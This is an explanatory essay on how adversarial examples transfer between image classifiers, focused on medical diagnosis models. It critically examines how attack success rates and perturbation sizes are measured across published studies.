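# Measuring how adversarial examples transfer between safety-critical image classifiers

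## Adversarial examples, transfer and high-stakes image classification

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most of the research concerns images. The altered image usually looks the same as the original to a person, but the model classifies it differently, often with high confidence. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported this effect in deep neural networks and found that the same alteration could also fool a second network trained on different images. Researchers call this transfer. It lets an attacker create an adversarial example using their own model, then use it against another model whose internals they have never seen.

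### What an image classifier outputs

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in total. The classifier turns these into one number for each possible label.

In a single-label task exactly one label is right. The network computes a raw score $z_i$ (a logit) for each label and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

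$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The label with the highest probability is the prediction. A skin classifier that assigns 0.97 to "benign" and 0.03 to "malignant" predicts that the mole is benign.

A chest X-ray can show several findings at once, such as an enlarged heart and fluid around a lung. A multi-label classifier therefore gives each finding its own probability, and these need not sum to 1. A separate threshold for each finding turns its probability into a yes or a no. *CheXpert* (2019), a dataset of 224,316 chest radiographs from 65,240 patients, uses this setup with 14 labels. An attack on such a model might flip one of the 14 answers or most of them.

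In an ordinal task the labels have an order. The standard example is grading diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the retina, from photographs of the back of the eye. The grades run from 0 (no apparent retinopathy) through mild, moderate and severe disease to 4, the proliferative stage. In *Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy Using Bichannel Convolutional Neural Network*, 16,500 of the 21,123 photographs are grade 0 and only 645 are grade 4. Grades 2 and above are "referable", meaning the patient should see an eye specialist. *ORDER-DR*, a validation study of automated grading, notes that the grade also guides how soon the patient should come back. Mistaking a 4 for a 0 is therefore more serious than mistaking a 4 for a 3, but a plain count of wrong answers weights both equally.

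### Making an adversarial example

Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its correct label and $f$ for the classifier. An adversarial example $x^*$ satisfies

$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(x^*) \neq y, \qquad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The expression $\|x^* - x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value in the image, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attack may make to any value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and $\epsilon$ is 16, the attack may change each of the 150,528 values by at most 16 levels. The bound is a proxy for "looks the same to a person", which has no known formula.

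The simplest way of finding such an image is the fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It borrows the machinery of training. A network in training has a loss, a number that grows as its answers get worse; a common choice is $J = -\log p_y$, which is 0.01 when the correct label gets a probability of 0.99 and 2.3 when it gets 0.1. Training software computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the network's parameters, then adjusts the parameters to bring the loss down. The attacker leaves the parameters alone, computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value, and adjusts the pixels to push the loss up:

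$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

For example, three pixels might have values of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1, and loss gradients of 3.1, −0.002 and 0.4. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the new values are 0.51, 0.19 and 0.81. Only the sign of the gradient matters, so each value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes matter using a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If there are $n$ inputs and the average size of a weight is $m$, the attack shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, so for a fixed $\epsilon$ the shift grows with the number of inputs. For an image of 150,528 values, an average weight of 0.01 (an invented but modest figure) and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the shift is about 10.5, enough to lower the probability of the correct label in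 a two-class model from 0.99 to about 0.003. Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because its effects on different inputs mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same explanation to apply.

Later attacks build on this single step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent the standard test. This attack takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves any value outside the budget back to its limit. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) introduced variants that add a decaying sum of earlier gradients to each new one, so that the attack follows directions that persist across steps rather than directions specific to one point. Ensemble attacks compute the gradient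 on several models together, in the hope that a change that fools all of them will also fool another model.

### Transfer from a surrogate to a target

All these methods need a gradient, and computing it requires the model's parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the parameters of the model being attacked. A hospital or its supplier will normally keep a diagnostic model's parameters secret, but an attacker can get around this with transfer, which requires no leaked information about the hospital's model. The attacker trains or downloads another model for the same job (the surrogate), makes adversarial examples on it, and submits them to the hospital's model (the target).

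The usual explanation for transfer is that models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied networks trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They found that the boundaries of different networks lined up well, but the networks' gradients were close to perpendicular to each other.

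An attack can also fit its surrogate too closely. Dong and colleagues made adversarial examples on an ImageNet network, Inception v3, and tested them on the related Inception v4. The single-step attack fooled the surrogate 72.3% of the time and the target 28.2% of the time. Repeating the step raised success on the surrogate to 100% but lowered it on the target to 22.8%. Adding momentum kept success on the surrogate at 100% and raised it on the target to 48.8%. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran more than a hundred transfer attacks under one protocol, with perturbations limited to 16 levels out of 255. From a ResNet-50 surrogate to a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, the plain iterative attack succeeded 7.5% of the time and the momentum attack 14.5%. OPS, a recent attack that brings random transformations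 into the gradient calculation, reached 90.6%.

Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore protects it much less than the 2017 figures suggested, at least for everyday photographs. It is less clear how far this holds for medical scans. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* that medical tasks differ from ordinary vision tasks in data size, features and task patterns, so methods for one are hard to apply directly to the other. However, they also cite work in which medical images proved more vulnerable than ordinary ones.

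An attacker can also target a secret model by querying it repeatedly. In a query-based black-box attack, the attacker submits many versions of an image and uses the model's outputs, either probabilities or bare labels, to choose the next version. According to the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That many are easy to send to an open web service, but a thousand near-identical images of one patient's mole might attract attention in a system that checks insurance claims, whereas a transfer attack can send a single image. An attacker can also combine the two approaches by using queries to train a better surrogate.

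Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose. Liu and colleagues found that untargeted examples transfer easily. When they tested examples made on one network on a different network, the second network labelled only 5% to 39% of the images correctly, depending on the pair, though the changes to the images were large. Targeted examples made on a single network also fooled other networks, but almost never into giving the chosen label. Targeted examples made on an ensemble of networks did transfer with the chosen label, and some also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model and training data were unknown to the attackers. In a two-class task, the two goals are the same because there is only one wrong label.

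### Three medical classifiers in 2018

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) brought this work to medicine in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They built three classifiers modelled on the best published systems of the time. One detected referable diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, one detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, and one detected melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. Each was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained further on public medical images. All three classifiers were binary, so they grouped the five retinopathy grades into "referable" and "not referable".

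They attacked each classifier with projected gradient descent, using 20 steps and a perturbation budget of 0.02, or about 5 levels in 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They also tried adversarial patches, which are conspicuous stickers that an attacker can compute once and place on any image. For the transfer test, they made the examples on a separately trained model of the same architecture. As a control, they pasted patches cut from real images that the classifier had assigned to the target class with high confidence. The accuracies were as follows:

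| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Gradient attack, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient attack, transfer | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, transfer | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The transferred gradient attack nearly reversed the skin classifier's ranking of diseased and healthy images, even where it failed to push an image over the decision threshold. The classifier's area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, fell from 0.858 to 0.071. By another measure, the skin classifier seems to have held up best against this attack.

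The transfer test favoured the attacker by assuming knowledge of the target's architecture, though not its parameters. NIST would class this as a gray-box attack, which falls between full knowledge of the model and none. Finlayson and colleagues reasonably defend this choice on the grounds that nearly all the successful published medical classifiers were fine-tuned versions of a few ImageNet networks, so an attacker could guess the architecture or read it in a journal. Still, the test used only one surrogate per target, so it provides little evidence of how an attack would transfer if the attacker guessed wrong.

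Finlayson and colleagues also argue that doctors, insurers and drug companies could have motives to attack medical classifiers. American dermatologists are paid for each procedure, and the paper cites one in Florida who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If an insurer required a classifier to confirm that each mole was suspicious before paying for its removal, a doctor like that would want harmless moles classified as malignant. An insurer obliged to pay for eye surgery after every confirmed diagnosis of retinopathy would want mildly diseased eyes classified as healthy. A drug company might want tumours to look smaller at the end of a trial. In each case the attacker could alter only borderline images, where experts already disagree and a human reviewer would struggle to prove that anything was wrong.

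In Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), Matthew Lungren of Stanford University called the attack scenarios a bit far-fetched, since there are "a lot of easier ways to defraud the system". Finlayson did not expect murder by misdiagnosis and pointed instead to billing. His paper addresses the most obvious of the easier frauds, which is to submit a photograph of somebody else's melanoma. Retinas, X-rays and skin are nearly as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could check identity and catch the swap. The patient's own image with adversarial noise added would pass that check. The threat therefore depends on insurers first closing off the simpler frauds.

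The record so far favours Lungren. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* that nobody had yet found such an attack in health care. The real-world cases that NIST describes six years later come from face recognition, phishing pages and malware. The people evading one commercial phishing detector mostly cropped, masked or blurred their images and computed no gradients. But attackers had little to gain while few payments depended on a classifier's output, so the lack of known attacks in health care is weak evidence about what will happen once many payments depend on one.

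### Two attacks with one success rate

Attackers may have motives to cause either of two opposite kinds of error, but the accuracies in the table count both kinds together. The attack success rate, the usual measure of transfer, also combines them, since it is roughly the share of adversarial examples that the target gets wrong.

Attacks with the same success rate can differ in the harm they cause and the conditions they need. Suppose two attackers each alter 100 images that a melanoma classifier had classified correctly, and each succeeds with 80. The first attacker gets harmless moles classified as suspected cancers, so 80 people face a frightening letter and an unnecessary biopsy. The second gets melanomas classified as harmless moles, and 80 people go home with untreated cancer. The success rate is 80% in both cases. It would still be 80% if one attack needed visible changes and the other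 did not, or if one worked from almost any surrogate and the other only from a surrogate nearly identical to the target. To distinguish such attacks, a measure of transfer would have to record the type of error, how visible the changes were, and which surrogates worked.

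## What the attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is a fraction, and papers differ over which images belong in the denominator and which errors belong in the numerator. The transfer benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses the simplest version:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f_t(x_i^*) \neq y_i\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of adversarial examples and $f_t$ is the target model. The bracket equals 1 when the target's prediction differs from the true label and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't include the target's prediction on the unaltered image, so it also counts mistakes the target would have made without the attack.

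Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, leave those mistakes out. They tested transfer between 60 detectors of AI-manipulated faces, and for each target they kept only $C_t$, the set of images that it had classified correctly before the attack:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1}{|C_t|}\sum_{i \in C_t} \mathbf{1}\big[f_t(x_i^*) \neq y_i\big]$$

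This separates the failures that the attack caused from those that were already there, and makes targets of different accuracy easier to compare.

### One attack, several rates

Suppose a target gets 40 of 100 images wrong before an attack and 55 wrong after it. Of the 55 errors, 38 are old and 17 are new. The attack has accidentally turned the other two old errors into right answers, which can happen because the attacker was working on a different model. Suppose also that the attack fooled the surrogate on 40 of the 60 images that the target first got right, and that 16 of those 40 fooled the target too. The same attack then has several success rates:

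| Count | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All errors, over all images | 55 / 100 | 55% |
| New errors, over images the target first got right | 17 / 60 | 28% |
| New errors, over those of the 60 that fooled the surrogate | 16 / 40 | 40% |
| New errors that also fooled the surrogate, over all images | 16 / 100 | 16% |
| Changed answers, over all images, if there are two classes | 19 / 100 | 19% |

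An attack that did nothing at all would score 40% by the first rule and 0% by the second.

An attacker would want the 40% in the third row, which is the chance that an example that fools the surrogate also fools the target, because attackers can test each example on the surrogate and discard the failures. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) calls this the untargeted transfer rate. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) also uses a conditional rate, and criticizes the joint probability in the fourth row for depending on the accuracy of both models and the attack's success on its own surrogate, as well as on transfer. But the conditional rate can make a weak attack look strong. An attack that fools the surrogate on only two images scores 100% if both transfer. A hospital that wants to know what share of its correct diagnoses an attack could overturn needs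 the 28%.

The last row defines "wrong" differently. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three definitions. "Prediction change" requires the answer to differ from the model's earlier answer, "corrupted instance" from the true label of the original image, and "error region" from the true label of the altered image. In the example, prediction change counts the 17 new errors and the two corrections. With more than two classes, it could count up to 57 images, because the 38 images that were wrong both times might have moved from one wrong label to another.

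The three definitions agree if the model classified the original image correctly and the alteration doesn't change the true label. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, found that evaluations implicitly assume both. In medicine, the second assumption is safe when the label comes from a biopsy, because adding noise to a photograph of a mole doesn't change the biopsy result. It is less safe when the label is a radiologist's reading of the same image and the noise is strong enough to hide what the radiologist saw.

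### Old errors in published results

Errors that a model already made before the attack probably explain why weak and strong attacks score similarly on one target in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. That target is adversarially trained, meaning that its training included adversarial examples to make it more resistant. The single-step attack scored 40.0% on this model, the plain iterative attack 39.7% and the momentum attack 40.6%. On VGG-16, an ordinary network, the same three attacks ranged from 36.5% to 57.9%. Most of the other untargeted attacks scored between 38% and 50% on the adversarially trained model.

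A fixed set of images that the model misclassifies even without an attack would produce that floor. This is an inference, because the benchmark does not give the model's error rate on clean images, but the targeted attacks support it. An existing error will rarely match the label the attacker chose, and nearly all the targeted attacks scored 0.3% or less on this model.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested only images that every surrogate and target had classified correctly. A basic iterative attack made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of these images. Their perturbation budget was 4 levels out of 255 rather than 16, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the success rate in this test had no floor near 40%.

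They also divide the transfer rate by the target's own white-box rate, to correct for targets that are hard to fool even with full access. Examples made on one adversarially trained transformer, Swin-B, fooled another, ViT-B, 13.6% of the time, but even the white-box attack on ViT-B succeeded only 42.0% of the time. The ratio is 0.32, so an attacker without access to the target did about a third as well as one with it.

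Filtering, however, leaves only images that every model gets right, which are probably easier than average and harder to push over a decision boundary. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) used non-adversarial changes to sort images into fragile and hard ones, and reported transfer separately for each. In the insurance frauds that Finlayson and colleagues describe, a fraudster would alter borderline cases, so the fragile images matter most and a rate computed on easy images could understate the risk.

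### Noise controls and the area under the curve

Even a new error may owe nothing to the attacker's calculations. Any sufficiently large change will spoil an image, and a fair test therefore compares the attack with a meaningless change of the same size. One option is random noise that moves each pixel value up or down by the full budget. Another is to shuffle the adversarial perturbation, moving its values to random positions. Shuffling preserves the largest change and the total size of the perturbation but destroys its pattern. If $\delta$ is the attack's perturbation and $\eta$ is the control, the part of the success rate that depends on the pattern is

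$$\mathrm{ASR}(x+\delta) - \mathrm{ASR}(x+\eta).$$

If noise of the same size causes 5 new errors among the 60 images in the example, its rate is 8%, and the pattern accounts for 20 of the attack's 28 percentage points. Shuffling is an imperfect control because it also breaks up any smooth patches in the perturbation, and a network may react differently to smooth and grainy changes. A perturbation made for a different image would keep the texture.

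Some large effects are hard to interpret without a control. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that the best attack they tried from a ResNet-50 surrogate averaged 71.9% on three other networks with a budget of 16 levels, but 14.3% with a budget of 4. They suspect that the high rates at the larger budget are partly due to general damage to the image. But a smaller budget also weakens a genuinely adversarial pattern, so the drop alone can't show whether they are right. Their own results give some reason for doubt, because the basic iterative attack averaged only 6.2% on the same networks, also with a budget of 16 levels. Changes of that size evidently do little harm unless they have the right pattern.

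The other correction deals with thresholds. The success rate changes with the cut-off that turns a probability of disease into a diagnosis. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) needs no cut-off, because it depends only on how the scores rank diseased images against healthy ones. The measure of harm is then the fall in AUC:

$$\Delta\mathrm{AUC} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{attacked}}$$

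Suppose a classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 gives every diseased image a score of 0.9 and every healthy image a score of 0.2. One attack lowers the diseased images' scores to 0.4 and another lowers them to 0.1, and neither changes the healthy images' scores. Both attacks make the classifier miss all the disease, and with equal numbers of diseased and healthy images both have a success rate of 50%. But after the first attack the AUC is still 1, and a cut-off of 0.3 would restore every diagnosis. After the second, the AUC is 0 and no cut-off would help. The skin classifier that Finlayson and colleagues attacked was close to the second case, with its ranking nearly reversed.

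AUC has drawbacks of its own. It combines results across all cut-offs, but a clinic uses only one, and the patient's treatment depends on which side of it the score falls. AUC also describes a whole set of images, so an attacker who alters three scans in a thousand barely changes it. Nor does it show whether the errors were missed diseases or false alarms. AUC therefore supplements the success rate, and Bortsova and colleagues used it together with a noise control in their study of medical images.

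### Four commercial vision services

Successful attacks are harder to count when the surrogate and target use different labels. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, faced this problem when they attacked Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They used nine attack algorithms and varied the surrogate's design, depth, pretraining and training data, for 180 settings. With 200 starting images per setting, they made 36,000 adversarial examples for recognising objects and another 36,000 for classifying faces as male or female, a task Google's service did not offer.

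The services return several labels, each with a confidence score. For a photograph labelled "baseball" in ImageNet, Amazon's service returned "sports" at 91.7%, "sphere" at 86.7% and "baseball" at 78.9%. Mao and colleagues therefore reviewed the labels each service returned for the unaltered images and listed by hand which were acceptable for each class. They ignored labels that scored below 50% for Google and Amazon, and below 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, whose services give lower scores.

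They then defined two rates, both over all the examples sent:

- The misclassification rate is the share for which no acceptable label for the original class scores above the threshold.
- The matching rate is the share for which an acceptable label for the surrogate's wrong answer does.

A response can satisfy both conditions, only one, or neither. If the score for the only acceptable label falls from 52% to 49% on Google's service, the example counts as misclassified even though the service has returned no new label. A hand-made list that is too short also raises the misclassification rate and lowers the matching rate, while one that is too generous does the reverse.

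The averages over all settings with ResNet surrogates, which make up 162 of the 180, were as follows:

| Service | Misclassification | Matching | Female classed as male | Male classed as female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | – | – |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

Alibaba's service had the lowest misclassification rate but nearly the highest matching rate, because it often returned the correct label along with the attacker's. On faces, Baidu's service was more likely to classify men as women and Alibaba's to classify women as men, a difference that a single gender error rate would not have shown. Mao and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the services, since they cover few classes and depend on the lists and thresholds.

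None of these rates excludes images that the service misclassified before the attack, which affects at least one of the study's conclusions. Mao and colleagues found that images the surrogate already misclassified made better adversarial examples, and attributed this to the images being closer to the boundary between classes. That may be right, but a service is also most likely to misclassify hard images without any attack, which could account for some of the higher success rate.

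Their finding about size is more interesting. The usual budget limits the largest change to any pixel value, known as the $L_\infty$ size. The $L_2$ size instead adds up the squares of all the changes and takes the square root:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

Changing one value of an input by 0.1 gives an $L_2$ size of 0.1. Changing all 150,528 values of a typical input by 0.1 gives an $L_2$ size of 38.8, although the largest change, which is the $L_\infty$ size, is still 0.1. Across the attacks on object recognition, the misclassification rate's correlation with $L_2$ size exceeded 0.8, while its correlation with $L_\infty$ size reached only 0.41.

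A correlation like this could come from differences between the algorithms. Some stop at the smallest change they find that fools the surrogate, which leaves little margin for a different model. The single-step attack changes almost every pixel by the full amount allowed. To test this directly, Mao and colleagues moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random, redrawing up to 1,000 times until the surrogate misclassified the image. These perturbations used no gradients, but they produced misclassification rates of 39.1% on Google's service, 36.7% on Baidu's, 25.4% on Alibaba's and 16.5% on Amazon's, higher than the rates for many gradient attacks with the same maximum pixel change.

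This is good evidence that the total amount of change matters. The surrogate helped select the noise, so this isn't quite a noise control. But it suggests that unselected noise of this size would have caused many errors. If so, some of what the study counts as transfer is just damage to the image.

The study's practical advice is now outdated. Mao and colleagues recommended the single-step attack, which transferred better than its iterative version. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the single-step attack still transfers better from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, with a success rate of 54.6% against 36.5%, but OPS, a recent attack based on random transformations, reaches 98.8%.

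### Missed disease and false alarms

In medicine the equivalents of the two gender rates are the rate of missed disease and the rate of false alarms. Counting only images that the target first got right, they are

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{miss}} = P\big(f_t(x^*) = \text{healthy} \mid y = f_t(x) = \text{diseased}\big)$$

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{alarm}} = P\big(f_t(x^*) = \text{diseased} \mid y = f_t(x) = \text{healthy}\big)$$

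The overall success rate is an average of these two, weighted by the number of diseased and healthy images in the test. Suppose an attack hides disease in 50% of the people who have it and causes false alarms in 10% of healthy people. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its overall rate is 30%. In a screening programme where 5% of people have the disease, the overall rate is 12%. An attack with the two rates swapped also scores 30% on the balanced set but 48% in the screening programme. Retinal datasets consist mostly of healthy eyes, so an overall rate on one of them mostly measures how easy it is to cause false alarms.

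Gabriel and Yusuf's (2026) audit, *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, shows how much the breakdown can add. They trained a DenseNet121 network to sort chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy, then tested it on 50 images from each class. A single-step attack with a budget of 0.021 reduced accuracy from 89.3% to about 62%. The table shows how the network classified the images of COVID-19 and healthy patients. The figures for unaltered images follow from the reported precision and recall.

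| Patients | Called COVID | Called other pneumonia | Called healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID, unaltered | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| COVID, attacked | 36 | 13 | 1 |
| Healthy, unaltered | 3 | 8 | 39 |
| Healthy, attacked | 5 | 24 | 21 |

The attack raised the number of false alarms among the 50 healthy patients from 11 to 29. Gabriel and Yusuf say their most dangerous finding is that 24 healthy patients were diagnosed with other pneumonia after the attack, but the classifier had already given eight healthy patients that diagnosis before it. The attack caused errors for at least 18 (46%) of the 39 healthy patients the classifier had first classified correctly.

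The classifier missed COVID in 14 of 50 patients, or 28%, and all of those errors were new. Only one of the 14 patients got a clean bill of health. The other 13 would still receive attention for pneumonia, though perhaps not isolation. Whether they count as missed disease depends on what the hospital does next, and a cost matrix, which assigns a number to the harm of each wrong answer, can record the difference. (X-rays with several findings at once need other measures, such as k-robust accuracy.)

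The attack in this audit was white-box, so the figures show how fragile that classifier is but don't measure transfer. Gabriel and Yusuf suggest that scanner differences and JPEG compression could cause similar failures in clinical systems, because these change pixels by similar amounts. That conclusion needs a noise control, which they lack, because a perturbation designed to raise the loss usually does far more damage than an accidental one of equal size. Blurring the attacked images as a defence cut accuracy to 34.7%, but there is no result for blurred images that had not been attacked, so the blur itself may have caused much of the drop.

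### Unfair comparisons between attacks

Researchers mostly use the success rate to show that a new attack beats older ones, and that comparison depends as much on the test conditions as on the formula. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents TA-Bench, which tests more than 30 methods under the same conditions on ImageNet. It uses 5,000 images that all the target models classified correctly and reports the targets' accuracy after the attack instead of a success rate. This makes it easier to add a new target later, because a proper success rate would require discarding every image the new model misclassifies before the attack.

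In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues found that earlier papers often fed adversarial images to the target without the resizing and cropping that a deployed system would apply. Restoring those steps raised the targets' average accuracy against the plain iterative attack from 86.16% to 87.79%. Because the targets had classified every original image correctly, the attack's success rate fell from 13.8% to 12.2%. Li and colleagues also found that improvements that worked alone could fail in combination. Adding either of two established image transformations to their strongest combination of methods made the attack slightly weaker.

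In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues find that unfair comparisons persist. Several newer gradient-based attacks do worse than VMI-FGSM, which averaged 52.7%; two of them averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Their inventors had presumably compared them with weaker attacks. Attacks that transform the input image usually beat attacks that only refine the gradient, so a new transformation attack can look impressive just because it was compared with gradient attacks. An attacker can also combine the two types, which makes comparing them less meaningful.

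The benchmark lists some less obvious sources of unfairness:

- **Pretrained weights.** Newer versions of the standard ResNet models had better training and resist attack better, so results depend on which version the researcher downloaded.
- **Unsaved images.** Many studies test adversarial examples as decimal numbers in memory. Saving an image rounds each pixel to a whole level, which erases a change of 0.3 of a level.
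- **Computation.** Some attacks calculate many gradients per step and gain much of their success that way. Suya and colleagues likewise recommend giving each attack the same running time instead of the same number of steps.

The choice of targets can reverse a ranking too. An attack that resizes and pads the image averaged 49.6% in the benchmark, and one that shifts the image averaged 38.8%. Against DiffPure, a defence that tries to clean the image before classifying it, the shifting attack scored 32.3% and the resizing attack 19.9%. The benchmark's averages include the surrogate among the thirteen models, and leaving it out lowers the plain iterative attack's average from 27.7% to 21.7%.

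Together, these choices can make a large difference to the success rate. OPS scored 90.6% against a vision transformer in this benchmark but 65.0% in tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, which used the same surrogate design and budget. Images that the transformer misclassified before the attack can explain little of the gap, because the plain iterative attack scored very low on the benchmark's transformer even with those images counted. The rest may come from different pretrained weights, or from keeping only the images that every model classified correctly before the attack, which leaves easier images.

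## How large and how visible a perturbation is

A transfer paper normally reports the success rate with the perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attacker was allowed to make. A change within the budget may still be noticeable, though readers tend to assume it isn't. Distortion, the size of the change actually made, has to be measured separately, and common measures of it can rank the same two images in opposite orders.

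### Pixel differences

Write $\delta$ for the change to an image and $n$ for the number of values in it. The largest pixel change is then $\|\delta\|_\infty$ and the L2 distance is $\|\delta\|_2$. The root mean square error (RMSE) is

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

The largest pixel change does not depend on how many values changed, so it is a poor measure for attacks that alter only a few pixels, like those in *Attacking medical images with minimal noise*.

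The L2 distance counts every change, but it grows with the size of the image. Moving every value by 8 levels gives an L2 distance of 443 for a 32 by 32 colour thumbnail and 3,104 for a 224 by 224 colour image. The RMSE corrects for this and is 8 for both. Neither measure depends on where the changes are. Adding a white square of 7 by 7 pixels to a black 224 by 224 image gives almost the same L2 distance as adding faint grain of 8 levels across the whole image.

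Imaging papers often convert the RMSE into a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{RMSE}^2} = 20\log_{10}\frac{L\sqrt{n}}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

Here $L$ is the range of possible values, 255 for ordinary images, and a higher PSNR means a smaller change. If an attack moves every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by its full budget, the figures are:

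| Budget (levels of 255) | RMSE | L2 distance | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 776 | 42.1 dB |
| 8 | 8 | 3,104 | 30.1 dB |
| 32 | 32 | 12,415 | 18.0 dB |

For images of the same size and pixel range, PSNR is a fixed function of the mean squared error, so a paper that reports both PSNR and L2 distance reports the same measurement twice. Averages over several images are a partial exception. If two images have RMSEs of 2 and 8, their average PSNR is 36.1 dB, but the average of their squared errors corresponds to 32.8 dB.

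The choice of $L$ causes more trouble, especially with medical scans. A CT scan stored on a scale from 0 to 4,095 might use only the first 1,000 levels. Setting $L$ to 4,095 instead of 1,000 adds 12.2 dB to the PSNR, about as much as shrinking the perturbation to a quarter of its size. *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Regularized Reconstruction Methods for Low-Dose Computed Tomography* (2026) sets $L$ to the range of the reference image, so the same perturbation gets a different PSNR on scans with different ranges. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on evaluating synthetic radiology images, criticizes PSNR for this sensitivity.

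### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two images through a small window that slides across both. For the contents $x$ and $y$ of one window, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance. The constants, usually $C_1=(0.01L)^2$ and $C_2=(0.03L)^2$, prevent division by zero. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

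If an attack moves each value up or down by 8 levels in a pattern unrelated to the image, the SSIM is 0.48 where the image is flat and 0.93 where it already has texture with a standard deviation of 20 levels. Making a flat mid-grey area 8 levels brighter gives an SSIM of 0.998. All three changes have a PSNR of 30.1 dB, so SSIM adds information to the L2 distance. The SSIM differences roughly match what people see, because grain is easier to see on a smooth background and a slight brightening is barely noticeable.

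Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested how well pixel distances match what people see, in three online studies with 399 participants. In one study they altered 100 thumbnail photographs in two ways, both at an L2 distance of exactly 6 from the original with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, or a PSNR of 19.3 dB. One set started from images with a high SSIM to the originals and the other from images with a low SSIM. Participants correctly named the object in 93% of the originals, 89% of the high-SSIM versions and 57% of the low-SSIM versions. In a similar study with a budget of 0.1, the figures were 91%, 79% and 36%.

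The studies show that an L2 limit or a budget can allow both a change that hardly affects recognition and one that ruins it. They used tiny images with large perturbations, so they don't show that people could distinguish two changes of 2 levels each.

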